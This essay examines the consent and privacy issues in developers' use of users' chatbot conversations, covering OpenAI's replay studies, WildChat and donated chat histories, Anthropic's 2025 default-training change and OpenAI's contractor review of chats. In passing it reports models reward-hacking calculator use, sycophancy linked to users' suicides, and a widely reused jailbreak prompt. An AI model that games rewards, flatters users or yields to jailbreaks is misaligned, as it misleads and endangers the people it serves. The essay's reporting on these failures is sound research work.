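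People presumably read some of the chats as well. OpenAI checked the AI judges' accuracy by comparing their severity scores with those of human experts on a test set that included real conversations.

### Does leaving a switch on count as agreeing?

Both methods used chats only from people who had left on the model-improvement setting, which ChatGPT calls "Improve the model for everyone". Taken literally, that name covers testing a new model, since it is hard to improve a model without testing it. OpenAI's explanations of the setting are narrower. *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes a choice about whether conversations "help train OpenAI models". OpenAI's page about how it uses people's chats adds that training improves the models' general capabilities and safety. The March 2026 version of that page, from when the study was collecting its last chats, gave much the same account. None of these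 pages mentions giving old chats to unreleased models, so users who read them may have a less accurate idea of what the setting covers than users who read only its name.

The clearest permission is in OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), which allows the company to use personal data to improve its services and "conduct research", and to use de-identified data for the same purposes. The policy gives users notice of these uses, but its wording is too general for anyone to learn about replays from it.

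OpenAI's best defence is that replaying a chat is less intrusive than training on it. A model trained on a chat may later reproduce parts of it, but a replay leaves nothing in the model. Someone who has accepted training would therefore have little reason to object to a replay. That seems right, but it assumes that people have accepted training.

Many users who leave the model-training setting on probably haven't decided to do so. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in Britain who used chatbots at least once a week. Over half (53.8%) did not know whether companies could use their data to improve models, and another 10.5% believed that they did not. Only 14.1% knew that they could opt out, so most respondents could not have made a deliberate choice to leave the setting on. The survey dates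 from mid-2024, and awareness may have grown since.

Telling people about the training opt-out does not fully solve this. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, showed one-sentence descriptions of privacy controls to 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support. Participants had difficulty understanding how the opt-out works, and it did less to make them willing to confide in a chatbot than the option to delete conversations did. Some users also report that the opt-out is unreliable. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns* quotes one ChatGPT user who had opted out and said that a policy update turned data sharing back on.

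*Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) quotes another user, who complained that OpenAI had dropped "model training" from the name of the switch, so guides to opting out no longer matched the screen.

Participants in the study by Kwesi and colleagues valued deletion more than any other control. Many of them doubted that it would remove everything, and they were partly right. OpenAI removes a deleted chat within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the chat and cut its link to the account, which it may do when the model-improvement setting is on. Someone who regrets a confession and deletes it the next day therefore can't be sure of keeping it out of a later replay. This is a side effect of protecting privacy, since a company that has really cut the link can no longer find that person's chat to delete it.

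Users who leave the switch on have therefore only failed to opt out of something that OpenAI describes mainly as training, which is not informed consent to a replay. Still, replays are easier to defend than many other uses of private chats, because they change nothing for the user, software does the reading, and the published results are only rates. OpenAI could fix much of the problem by adding a sentence to its settings page: "We may also use your past chats, with identifying details removed, to test new models before release." A separate switch for testing would be better, and might give the company more data, because some people who refuse training because they fear a model will memorise their words would probably allow a test.

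### Who reviewed the work

Williams and colleagues report no review by an ethics board or anyone else outside OpenAI. They thank colleagues for feedback and cite the company's privacy rules. If the Common Rule had applied, the replays might well have qualified for its exemption for secondary research. Sheahan's study, which published stories about individuals, would have given a review board more to discuss.

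The public registration of the forecasts let outsiders see that the researchers had changed their predictions, and when. But it concerned the statistics. Outsiders still can't examine the chats or the grader's decisions, and only OpenAI could have stopped the study.

Review will become more important if OpenAI extends replays to agents, which use tools and act on a person's behalf. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, such as leaking sensitive information. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had the original session, a copy of the code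 as it stood at the time, a database of tool results from other conversations, and read-only access to network services.

An employer can reasonably collect all this about work done on its own systems. Collecting the same information from the public would mean copying people's files, and perhaps looking into their email or calendars, to find out what an unreleased model would have done there. OpenAI already has a separate setting for training on the full environments in which people use Codex, its coding tool. It would need to give users at least as clear a choice about replaying those environments.

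## Conversations that users chose to share

Some people have agreed to let researchers use their chatbot conversations in exchange for payment or free access. If those chats were good enough for safety research, developers would have much less reason to use everyone else's. OpenAI has tested this by repeating its replays with WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats, and comparing the results with those from its private data.

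### Free access in return for publication

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. They offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with no account required, through Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Before chatting, visitors had to accept an agreement that let the researchers use their chats for research and product development, publish them, and keep them for as long as necessary. A second window asked visitors to confirm that their data "may be published or shared".

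This process is much closer to informed consent than a model-improvement setting that is on by default. The request explicitly mentioned publication and appeared before users typed anything, and those who refused lost only access to a free service. That loss mattered for some, since about 30% of the IP addresses were in Russia, China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT. People in a hurry can also click through two consent windows without absorbing either.

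Some people who agreed to share their conversations included private information in them. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,000 English conversations from WildChat. Zhao and colleagues had already used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, but a second program still found personal details in over 70% of the users' queries. That figure is probably too high, because the program couldn't tell real names from invented ones and much of WildChat is fiction. But the researchers also found a real passport number and access keys for online services. Almost 15% of queries touched on sensitive matters that this kind of software doesn't look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

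Anyone can download the WildChat conversations. The Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit that hosts them, has its legal team review each release, according to Zhao and colleagues, who don't mention an ethics board.

### How well WildChat stood in for private data

Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and measured how often 19 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. They compared these rates with those in real ChatGPT use. For the three models that Williams and colleagues report on, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private chats.

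This is a surprisingly good result for chats that were two to three years old. About two-thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. In the WildChat replays, GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although the chats were older than the model.

WildChat worked less well for ranking models. When Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two models would do better, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful to an outsider with no other evidence, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

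The results were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour involving tools and agents, such as promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for these than for the rest. A few very large errors probably account for much of this difference, because Sheahan and Carroll also report an average error of only 3.6 times across all eight kinds of misalignment, including these six. Even so, WildChat consists mostly of short, simple chats, which are unlikely to predict well what a model does over hours of work with someone's files.

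WildChat was older than the private data and came from a different website. Either difference could explain the gap between 2.44 and 1.75, so the gap does not measure the effect of asking for consent. The test also provides no evidence about people who had switched off the model-improvement setting, because OpenAI left their chats out of both the private forecasts and the real-world rates.

Newer public data would help separate these explanations, but it is hard to find. A later version of WildChat runs to July 2025. However, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, used only the data from before September 2024 because the later data contained huge, irregular spikes in traffic that did not look like ordinary conversation.

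One advantage of public chats is that everybody can use the same ones, whereas developers can't give each other their users' private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For the 11 models that appeared in both, the ranking almost exactly matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial conversations to provoke serious misconduct. It is not clear what this means. WildChat may reveal something general about a model's safety, or Petri's scores may depend more on everyday failures than its designers intended. The OpenAI judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models.

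Researchers outside the companies also use WildChat to study failures. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) is based entirely on 100,000 of its English conversations. But the replies in those conversations come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers have long since replaced, so the original chats only show how older models behaved. Researchers can avoid this problem by replaying the chats, sending the users' messages to newer models.

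### Donated histories and paid panels

WildChat's users knew before they typed that strangers might read their words, but people who donate an existing ChatGPT history mostly wrote it without an audience in mind, and it may cover years. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people who used their right under European data-protection law to get a copy of their data and donated it for $5. An ethics board approved the research, and the researchers promised to delete the chats within three years of the study's end.

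These 300 people supplied 138,231 conversations. They had used ChatGPT for 714 days on average, whereas nearly 95% of the users in the larger version of WildChat had only one conversation. Karnam and colleagues could therefore track how the same people changed over time, which was not possible in Anthropic's study of disempowerment. For example, the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions about where to go next rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

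Paid panels can also be large. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* used over 1.1 million prompts that 2,626 American users supplied from July to October 2025, so its data were far more recent than WildChat's.

Researchers have collected more intimate chats in the same way. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reused conversations from an earlier survey of 303 adults who used the AI companion services Replika or Character.AI. Of these, 167 agreed to donate chats, but 37 sent only screenshots of fragments. Excluding those 37 people and any transcripts that were purely role-play left 114 conversations from 110 people. The researchers found signs of emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and visible harm to the user in 10.5%, or about 12 conversations. The sample is large enough to show what overreliance looks like, but far too small to estimate how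 common it is among millions of users.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and offered $20 for chat histories, but only 237 donated any. Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, report that 91.7% of 205 people in Switzerland agreed to donate their chats to help train a public, non-commercial model. Those chats were about an upcoming vote and had just taken place as part of the study, so the participants were giving away much less than the Character.AI users. The table also includes experienced online survey workers who were asked for their ChatGPT histories.

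| What researchers asked for | People asked | Donated or agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a Swiss vote, typed during the study | 205 | 92% |
| Chats with a Replika or Character.AI companion | 303 | 55% |
| ChatGPT history | 2,884 | 27% |
| Character.AI chats, chosen by the donor | 1,131 | 21% |

These figures depend partly on how the chats were collected and counted, not only on how private each kind of chat is. Character.AI donors had to install a browser extension and upload a file, and the 27% leaves out people who didn't finish the study. A developer could let users agree with one click. But everyone in the table had already volunteered for research, so the general public might well be less willing to share.

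More control did not make the Swiss participants more likely to donate. But those who could limit how their data would be used did so, which suggests that a yes-or-no choice doesn't capture preferences people would express if they could.

### What the donors agreed to

Consent to donate usually covers more than one study. The donors in the companion survey had agreed to later analysis by other researchers and to the publication of excerpts. Nguyen and colleagues still paraphrased the excerpts and used models on their own computers to analyse the chats, so that no outside company received them. Karnam and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o for their analysis, partly because the participants had already given these conversations to OpenAI.

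Broad wording in a consent form can permit uses that donors would hardly expect. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), researchers went back to the 767 survey workers who had donated ChatGPT histories and asked for their records from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They wanted to know how often participants get AI to do the work. The new consent form said the researchers might link the answers to "prior research records", but it didn't mention the ChatGPT histories. A university ethics board had approved this. Even so, someone who had donated their chats for science may not have realised that the same chats could show whether they had cheated.

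Consent is also weaker when people cannot withdraw their data. The consent form in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) gave participants the right to withdraw at any time, but it also explained that the researchers could not delete a donated history on request because they kept no link between the history and the person. OpenAI's de-identified chats have the same problem, though the participants who donated their histories learned about it beforehand.

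Publication is even harder to undo, because thousands of people may have copied the dataset, and its risks grow after people have agreed to it. WildChat's users consented before AI agents could search the web for the author of a text. Wen and Li found that some publicly downloadable models could name 15–28% of the people behind their synthetic interviews without searching. Those people had public web pages, so the figure doesn't apply to WildChat as a whole. But a company can't enforce its safeguards on a model running on someone else's computer.

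### People who never agreed

Users who donate their conversations cannot consent on behalf of the other people they mention. In WildChat, Mireshghallah and colleagues found information about people who had not been shown a consent window. A teacher asked for a recommendation letter that included a student's test score, a business message reported the price that a named contact had accepted, and another user mentioned that their parents were divorcing.

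It isn't known how often shared conversations contain information about other people. Mireshghallah and colleagues tried to label quoted emails and messages automatically, but dropped the category because the labels were wrong too often. Removing names helps, but anyone who knows the user will know who "my parents" are. Li points out that some of the scientists Anthropic interviewed criticised their colleagues. If someone traces such an interview to a published paper, the paper's author list may identify those colleagues.

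Shared and private chats both mention other people, which is a reason not to publish either kind rather than a reason to use private chats instead. Under the Common Rule, someone named in another person's chat may also count as a human subject. A review board would then usually have to find the study exempt or waive consent, because researchers have no practical way to ask everyone whom a million users mention. Donors can help by removing passages about others before they share their chats. Zhang and colleagues let donors do this on their own computers, before the researchers saw anything. This protects the people mentioned only if the donor thinks of them, but the donor is the person most likely to know what would embarrass them.

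### When the people who refuse are different

Suppose that 2% of all chats involve someone in crisis, and that the chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 1% of those chats and 0.01% of the others. The overall failure rate is

0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0.01% ≈ 0.030%.

Now suppose that people in crisis agree to share their chats half as often as everyone else. Crises then make up only about 1% of the shared chats, and the measured rate is

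0.0101 × 1% + 0.9899 × 0.01% ≈ 0.020%.

The researchers would miss a third of the problem.

This bias can reverse the result of a comparison between two models, even though it affects both. Suppose a new model, B, is safer than model A for people in crisis but slightly worse for everyone else.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in crisis chats | 1% | 0.6% |
| Failures in other chats | 0.01% | 0.016% |
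| True overall rate | 0.030% | 0.028% |
| Rate in the shared chats | 0.020% | 0.022% |

Model B is safer overall, but the volunteers' chats make it look worse. A developer that relied on the last row might keep the model that does more harm to the people who most need protection. Reporting crises separately would prevent this mistake if the volunteers' chats include enough of them.

The bias could raise or lower the measured rate. Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users with lower well-being were more likely to donate their chats, as were those who confided more in chatbots. If people in crisis were twice as likely as others to share, the measured rate in the first example would be 0.049%, well above the true rate. But these donors also chose which conversations to share, so an unhappy person may have donated many chats and withheld the worst one.

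Researchers can correct for some of this. If they know that crises make up 2% of all chats and 1% of the shared ones, they can count each shared crisis about twice and get back to 0.030%. But to know the 2%, they need software to read the chats of people who refused to share and count the crises there. The correction also assumes that the unshared crises resemble the shared ones. Zhang and colleagues used a more elaborate method that models who donates and adjusts the results accordingly. The model they report used age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the service, but not well-being.

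### How far volunteers could replace everyone else

Outsiders can already use opt-in data to compare models on ordinary conversational failures and discover what kinds of failure exist. It is arguably better than company logs for following individuals over time, since researchers can also interview or survey the donors. It also includes some misuse. WildChat's anonymity seems to have attracted people who wanted to break the rules, and one standard prompt for getting explicit stories out of ChatGPT appears 3,903 times in the dataset. Developers would still need their own records to find coordinated abuse.

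The main obstacle to studying rare conditions with donated conversations is finding enough donors, rather than enough conversations. Karnam and colleagues paid each donor $5 and got about 460 conversations from each. At that rate, 1.3 million conversations, as many as OpenAI used for its replays, would take about 2,800 donors and $14,000, plus the cost of finding them. By OpenAI's estimate, only about two of those donors would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. For now, only the developers can easily ask enough people to study conditions this rare.

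Agents are probably the hardest case, because much of the material needed to replay their work belongs to an employer or concerns other people, so a donor's consent would often not be enough. Volunteers could instead do realistic tasks with invented files, but this would make the replay look more like a test.

Research on ordinary chat mainly lacks a large, recent collection of conversations from people who were properly asked for consent. Sheahan and Carroll want developers to check open, consented datasets against their private data, so that outsiders know how far to trust those datasets. These checks would still use private chats. To learn how accurate WildChat was, OpenAI had to measure failure rates in at least about 200,000 private conversations for each model. But software can do that counting, and publishing the rates doesn't reveal what anyone wrote. Most studies that need people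 to read whole conversations, or that retell a user's story in public, could use conversations from volunteers.

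## Anthropic's 2025 switch to training on chats by default

Until September 2025, Anthropic did not train its models on most people's chats. An earlier version of its privacy policy allowed this only if the user had opted in or reported the material to the company, or if Anthropic had flagged the conversation for safety review. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) describes this policy as a significant selling point with people who cared about privacy. On 28 August 2025, the company announced that it would reverse the default. It gave safety as one of its reasons, which raises the question of how far safety can justify presuming users' consent.

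### The choice screen

The change in Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code used from those accounts. It did not apply to business, government or education accounts, or to customers who build their own software on Claude.

New users would choose at sign-up whether to allow training, and existing users got a pop-up window. *The Verge*'s report, *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*, describes a window with a heading in large letters that announced updates to terms and policies, and a big black "Accept" button at the bottom. A switch that allowed training was below the button in smaller print and already set to "On", so anyone who pressed Accept without reading further agreed to training.

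Users could postpone the choice by pressing "Not now" until a deadline. This was originally 28 September, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), but Anthropic later moved it to 8 October. After that, users had to choose a setting to continue using Claude, but they could select "off" and keep their accounts.

Anthropic describes this as giving users the choice to allow training, but Open Terms Archive is right to call it an opt-out. It was much more visible than most opt-outs, since every existing user eventually had to respond to the screen.

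The same switch set how long Anthropic would keep a conversation. Allowing training raised the period from 30 days to five years, which Anthropic said would help it develop models and improve their safety. Christakis points out that users may not have realised they were making both choices at once.

Anthropic gave two safety reasons for the change, saying that more data would make its systems better at detecting harmful content, such as scams and abuse, and less likely to flag harmless conversations. It also expected the data to improve future models' coding, analysis and reasoning. The announcement did not estimate the size of any of these benefits. *Anthropic users face a new choice* reports that when TechCrunch asked what had prompted the change, the company referred it to the blog post.

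The safety argument is weaker than it first appears, because Anthropic could already train its safety models on chats it had flagged. The new rule mainly added unflagged chats. These have some value for safety, since a detector has to learn what harmless conversations look like, and some unflagged chats will be harmful ones that the old detector missed. But a company would also want them for building a better coding assistant.

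### The terms in force now

The main terms have changed little since then. Anthropic told users in July 2026 that they could still control whether their conversations were used to improve its models, and the revision that took effect on 10 September mostly concerned South Korea, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*.

If a user turns the switch off, Anthropic keeps both their new and stored chats out of future training. It does not remove chats from training that has already started or from finished models. Deleting a chat also keeps it out of future training, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company erases deleted chats from its back-end systems within 30 days. Anthropic does not use "Incognito" chats to improve Claude, even when the switch is on.

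The 2025 terms covered only new or resumed chats, but Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company may use the entire related conversation. Someone who returned to an old thread to ask one more question therefore probably made the whole thread available, including messages written when Anthropic's policy was not to train on them.

Feedback is another exception. When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separated from the user's account details, and may train on it even if the user has opted out. The clause that allows this, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Consumer Terms*, also contains the exception for chats flagged for safety review.

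### The same setting at other companies

The Stanford study *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues, found that all six large US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) train on chats by default. It compared their policies as they stood in May 2025, then took account of Anthropic's change. The evidence is weaker for Amazon than for the others. Amazon's privacy policy does not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot, and their comparison table lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified".

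King and colleagues found that only Microsoft described removing personal details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training. Google trains on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opt in, and Microsoft excludes users under 18. Meta and OpenAI also let teenagers open accounts but did not mention treating their chats differently, so the researchers infer that both probably train on those chats by default. Anthropic does not accept users under 18, though it did not require users to prove their age before opening an account.

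Christakis compared five chatbots in February 2026 and looked at what users give up by opting out. The last column of the table combines those findings with Anthropic's terms.

| Chatbot | Trains by default? | Cost of opting out | Can feedback override the opt-out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | None stated | Yes |
| Gemini | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Loss of saved chat history | Apparently |
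| Claude | Yes | None stated; retention falls to 30 days | Yes |
| Grok | Yes | None stated | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Gemini's setup puts the most pressure on users. To keep Google from training on their chats, they have to give up the saved history that many people use to return to a conversation over several days, for instance to work on a document or follow up a health question. Grok users can opt out without giving up anything, but Christakis notes that new terms for X, the social network Grok is part of, took effect in January 2026 and allow X to use people's prompts "for any purpose". That seems to undercut the opt-out.

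Christakis found that one thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT or Grok cancels a user's opt-out for the whole conversation. Anthropic's terms contain the same exception for Claude. For Gemini, Christakis advises users who want the strictest protection to avoid giving feedback.

There is a reasonable case for treating feedback differently, because the user chose to send something to the company, but few people would guess that rating one answer also sends the rest of the conversation. The rule could also discourage useful reports. Someone who has opted out and then receives dangerous medical advice has to choose between warning the developer and keeping the rest of the chat out of training. Christakis recommends that a click never silently cancel an account-wide choice. A developer could follow this recommendation by asking users, when they click, whether it may use the whole conversation or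 only the answer.

These settings change often enough that news outlets publish guides to them. A recent guide, *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026), covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI.

### Why the preset matters so much

Suppose that out of 100 users, 30 are happy for a developer to train on their chats, 20 object, and 50 will keep whatever setting is the default. The developer gets the chats of 30 people under opt-in and 80 under opt-out, even though users' opinions are the same in both cases.

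People leave default settings alone partly because changing them takes effort and a preset can look like a recommendation. King and colleagues add that defaults are especially powerful when users can't see their effects, as with training, since Claude looks the same whether or not a user's chats are used. They also criticise OpenAI's wording, "Improve the model for everyone", because it makes refusing feel selfish.

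The best-known evidence on how many people change a default comes from organ donation. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% remained donors when they had to opt out, and 79% agreed when the question had no preset answer.

These results show that most people were willing to donate once they had to think about it. The opt-in figure greatly understated their willingness, and a developer could fairly argue that the same may be true of chats. But the results also suggest that a company whose users mostly agree with it has little need of a preset "yes". Anthropic was already interrupting every existing user and requiring an answer, so it could have shown two equally prominent buttons, "Allow" and "Don't allow", with neither selected. It would have lost only the people who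 had not really decided.

For chatbots, the evidence is less direct. In Grosse and Ebert's British survey, so few regular users knew about the opt-out that at most one in seven could have used it deliberately. Anthropic's pop-up must have informed a larger share of its users. The most useful figure would be the proportion of those users who switched training off, preferably with how long they spent on the screen. Anthropic could not have included this in its announcement, but it could publish it now without revealing anything about individuals.

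### What US law requires

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the main rules come from the states and from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency. King and colleagues treat the California Consumer Privacy Act as the strongest of the state laws. It gives Californians six rights over their personal information:

- to know what a company has collected
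- to correct it
- to delete it
- to stop the company from selling or sharing it
- to limit how the company uses and discloses sensitive details
- to receive equal treatment if they use these rights

None of these is a general right to refuse training. A developer that trains its model on its own users' chats does not obviously sell or share them. The right to limit the use of sensitive details may come closer, since the law counts health, sex life, religious beliefs and union membership as sensitive, and people discuss all of these with chatbots. But these details are scattered through ordinary conversation, so they are much harder to separate out than answers on a form.

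The California law also requires companies to collect no more data than they need and to tie each use of it to the reason they gave for collecting it. King and colleagues doubt that regulators can easily enforce this against general-purpose AI, because a company can argue that almost any conversation helps improve a product with so many uses. They also question whether developers meet the requirement for a comprehensive privacy policy, because for nearly every developer they found important information about chats only in separate notices and help pages. They had to read six documents for OpenAI alone.

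The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in February 2024 it warned AI companies that these could include starting to train on people's data and telling them only through a quiet, retroactive change to the terms. Anthropic announced its change publicly and gave users weeks to decide, and for the most part the change was not retroactive. Its treatment of resumed chats is most open to this criticism, because the training data can include messages people wrote under the old policy. A critic could also argue that small print and a preset switch obscured the choice, but that would be harder to argue given the public announcement and the time users had to decide.

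The FTC has imposed severe penalties for misusing personal information. King and colleagues list three companies it ordered to delete both the data and the algorithms built with it, including the former Weight Watchers, which had illegally collected children's health data. As of their 2025 paper, the FTC had taken no such action against a large developer of language models. Anthropic did not need permission from the FTC, the state of California or an ethics board before it changed the default.

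### What users expect

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 Americans who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. As a group, they considered chats more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. They leaned towards thinking their chats would not stay private, yet 47% had asked ChatGPT about health and 35% about their finances.

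The researchers then ran an experiment to find out which conditions make sharing acceptable. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations with an organisation. Software varied seven features at random:

- who received the chats, such as a hospital, a technology company or a university researcher
- which country the recipient was in
- the purpose, such as advertising, training AI or studying its risks to society
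- which conversations were shared
- whether the user had been asked for consent, informed or told nothing
- whether the chats were anonymised
- whether identifying details had been removed

Participants rated each scenario from 0 to 100 for how appropriate it was and how much it would concern them. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate each feature's separate effect from the 9,000 pairs of ratings.

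| Change to the scenario | Effect on appropriateness | Effect on concern |
|---|---|---|
| User told nothing, instead of asked for consent | −4.15 | +2.42 |
| User informed, instead of asked for consent | −0.37 (not significant) | +0.23 (not significant) |
| Identifying details left in | −2.03 | +2.33 |
| Chats not anonymised | −1.36 | +1.12 (not significant) |

Not being told affected participants' views the most. The recipient, the purpose, the country and the type of conversation had no significant effect. Participants were no more favourable to a study of AI's risks than to advertising, which counts against the assumption that people will readily make an exception for safety research.

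The effects were small, however. A scenario with all the protections, in which a hospital used the chats to improve people's experience with AI, scored about 41 for appropriateness. Removing the protections would lower that to about 34. Both scores are below the midpoint of 50, so these users disliked having their chats shared even with all the protections.

The experiment's design may explain some of this. Participants had to read thirty similar paragraphs, and half finished the entire survey in under 18 minutes, so they may have stopped noticing who the recipient was. The ChatGPT users studied by Monteiro and colleagues did distinguish between recipients, objecting more to advertisers than to the developer. The scenarios also described passing chats to an organisation, which may seem worse than a developer using the chats it already holds. When Tran and colleagues asked separately about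 a chatbot using people's chat history to personalise its answers, the average response was favourable, at 63 out of 100.

These results could lend Anthropic some support, because it told its users about the change, and scenarios where users were informed scored about as well as those where they were asked. But the consent scenarios said only that the user had been *asked*, not that they had agreed, so they can't show how people feel about a company that overrides a refusal or treats silence as consent.

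Other surveys have found similar results. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of over 2,000 American adults, in which 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information and fewer than 29% accepted its use for training. Christakis also cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. No large, nationally representative survey has yet measured what people believe happens to their chats.

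### The case for opt-out, and the replies

Developers can argue that opt-out gives them more representative data than volunteers would, and that a model trained mostly on volunteers' chats may serve everyone else less well. Microsoft's privacy documents make a similar argument, saying that a greater variety of conversations helps its models understand regional languages and cultures. This is a real advantage, but Anthropic has already accepted a large gap in its data by exempting business customers. King and colleagues object that the exemption creates two tiers of privacy, in which companies get by default what individuals have to ask for. Businesses do have a special reason for secrecy, since their chats often contain other people's confidential information, but many personal chats contain it too.

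A second argument is that everyone benefits from a safer model, including people who refuse to contribute their chats. If one person's chats help Claude recognise a new kind of scam, other users are less likely to lose their savings to it. Each user might therefore want everyone to contribute but not bother to opt in. This is a good reason to ask people firmly, and perhaps even to require an answer, but a weaker reason to choose the answer for them in advance.

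The harm to any one contributor is probably small but hard to measure. Models can memorise parts of their training data. Christakis describes a 2026 study in which researchers at Stanford and Yale got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel by asking it to continue sentences from the book. A private chat is much harder to extract because an outsider wouldn't know how it begins, and Christakis found few documented cases of chatbots repeating identifiable private conversations. Still, people who change their minds can't remove their chats from a finished model, which is a reason to make sure they actually decided to contribute them.

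Anthropic's best defence is that it gave users a real choice. They could refuse without losing anything and change their minds later, and Christakis considers the opt-out one of the more visible among the five chatbots. The offer was better than a notice buried in a privacy policy. It would meet the definition of informed consent for users who read and understood the screen, but not for those who pressed Accept to get back to work.

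The choice was also cruder than it needed to be, because one switch covers safety work, commercial improvement and five years of storage. Anthropic could offer one switch for safety systems and another for general training, each with its own retention period. Safety and commercial improvement can be hard to separate when developers train the chatbot itself, since the same training can make a model safer and more capable. Teaching Claude to answer medical questions accurately, for example, does both. But developers can train the software that detects abuse separately from the chatbot. Anthropic already distinguishes safety systems from general training when it reserves the right to use flagged chats from people who have opted out.

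## OpenAI's contractors and the human reading of chats

At OpenAI, the model-improvement setting also controls whether people may read a user's chats. Few users seem to have known this before September 2026, when Cox reported in 404 Media (*Inside ‘Project Lily’*, 2026) that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and criticise the chatbot's replies. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and some of the users' prompts.

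### What the reviewers did

The contractors read prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rated ChatGPT's replies. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports from the leaked material that reviewers checked whether a reply answered the question and looked for emojis, condescension, stock AI phrasing and sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. ChatGPT was not supposed to pass itself off as human, so it could say it had found some information but not that it had worked as a chef. Reviewers flagged obvious factual mistakes but did not otherwise grade accuracy.

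Reviewing the chats reportedly paid more than $50 an hour. One reviewer called the work "very rote" and said that the instructions kept changing and often contradicted each other. If so, OpenAI was exposing private conversations to get ratings that may not have been very consistent.

Only part of this was safety work. Project Lily ran separately from the teams that look for threats of violence or self-harm, and most of its criteria concerned style. The main exception is sycophancy. Cox notes that several lawsuits partly blame the sycophancy of an earlier model, GPT-4o, for users' suicides. Users are also bad at reporting sycophancy themselves, but an outside reader may notice flattery that the user enjoyed. In Anthropic's study of disempowerment, people gave above-average ratings to conversations that had left them with false beliefs.

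Reviewers did not see usernames, but Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that they could see a summary of what ChatGPT remembered about the user, displayed above the prompt. The summary sometimes showed what the person had used the chatbot for before and roughly where they lived. A reviewer who opened one chat could therefore learn things the user had mentioned in others. A plausible reason is that ChatGPT draws on those memories when it replies, so a reviewer may need them to judge whether a personal remark was apt, although they are not needed for tasks such as counting emojis.

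### Where the companies say so

Before publication, 404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. According to Constantin, the company did not answer at the time but pointed to a help page after the report came out.

*How OpenAI handles data in consumer services* lists four reasons authorised staff and outside service providers may look at users' content: investigating abuse or security incidents, giving support, handling legal matters, and improving OpenAI's models (unless the user has opted out). It also advises people not to enter sensitive information they "would not want reviewed or used". The passage seems to have been there by June 2026, so OpenAI had probably disclosed the practice before anyone exposed it.

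The disclosure was in the wrong place, though. Someone deciding whether to leave the setting on would more naturally read OpenAI's page about training, which explains how to opt out but does not mention human readers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Project Lily*, searched that page and OpenAI's European privacy policy the day after Cox's report and found no explicit mention of human readers in either. The disclosure itself refers to "a limited number" of people with access, which most readers would not take to mean hundreds of contractors.

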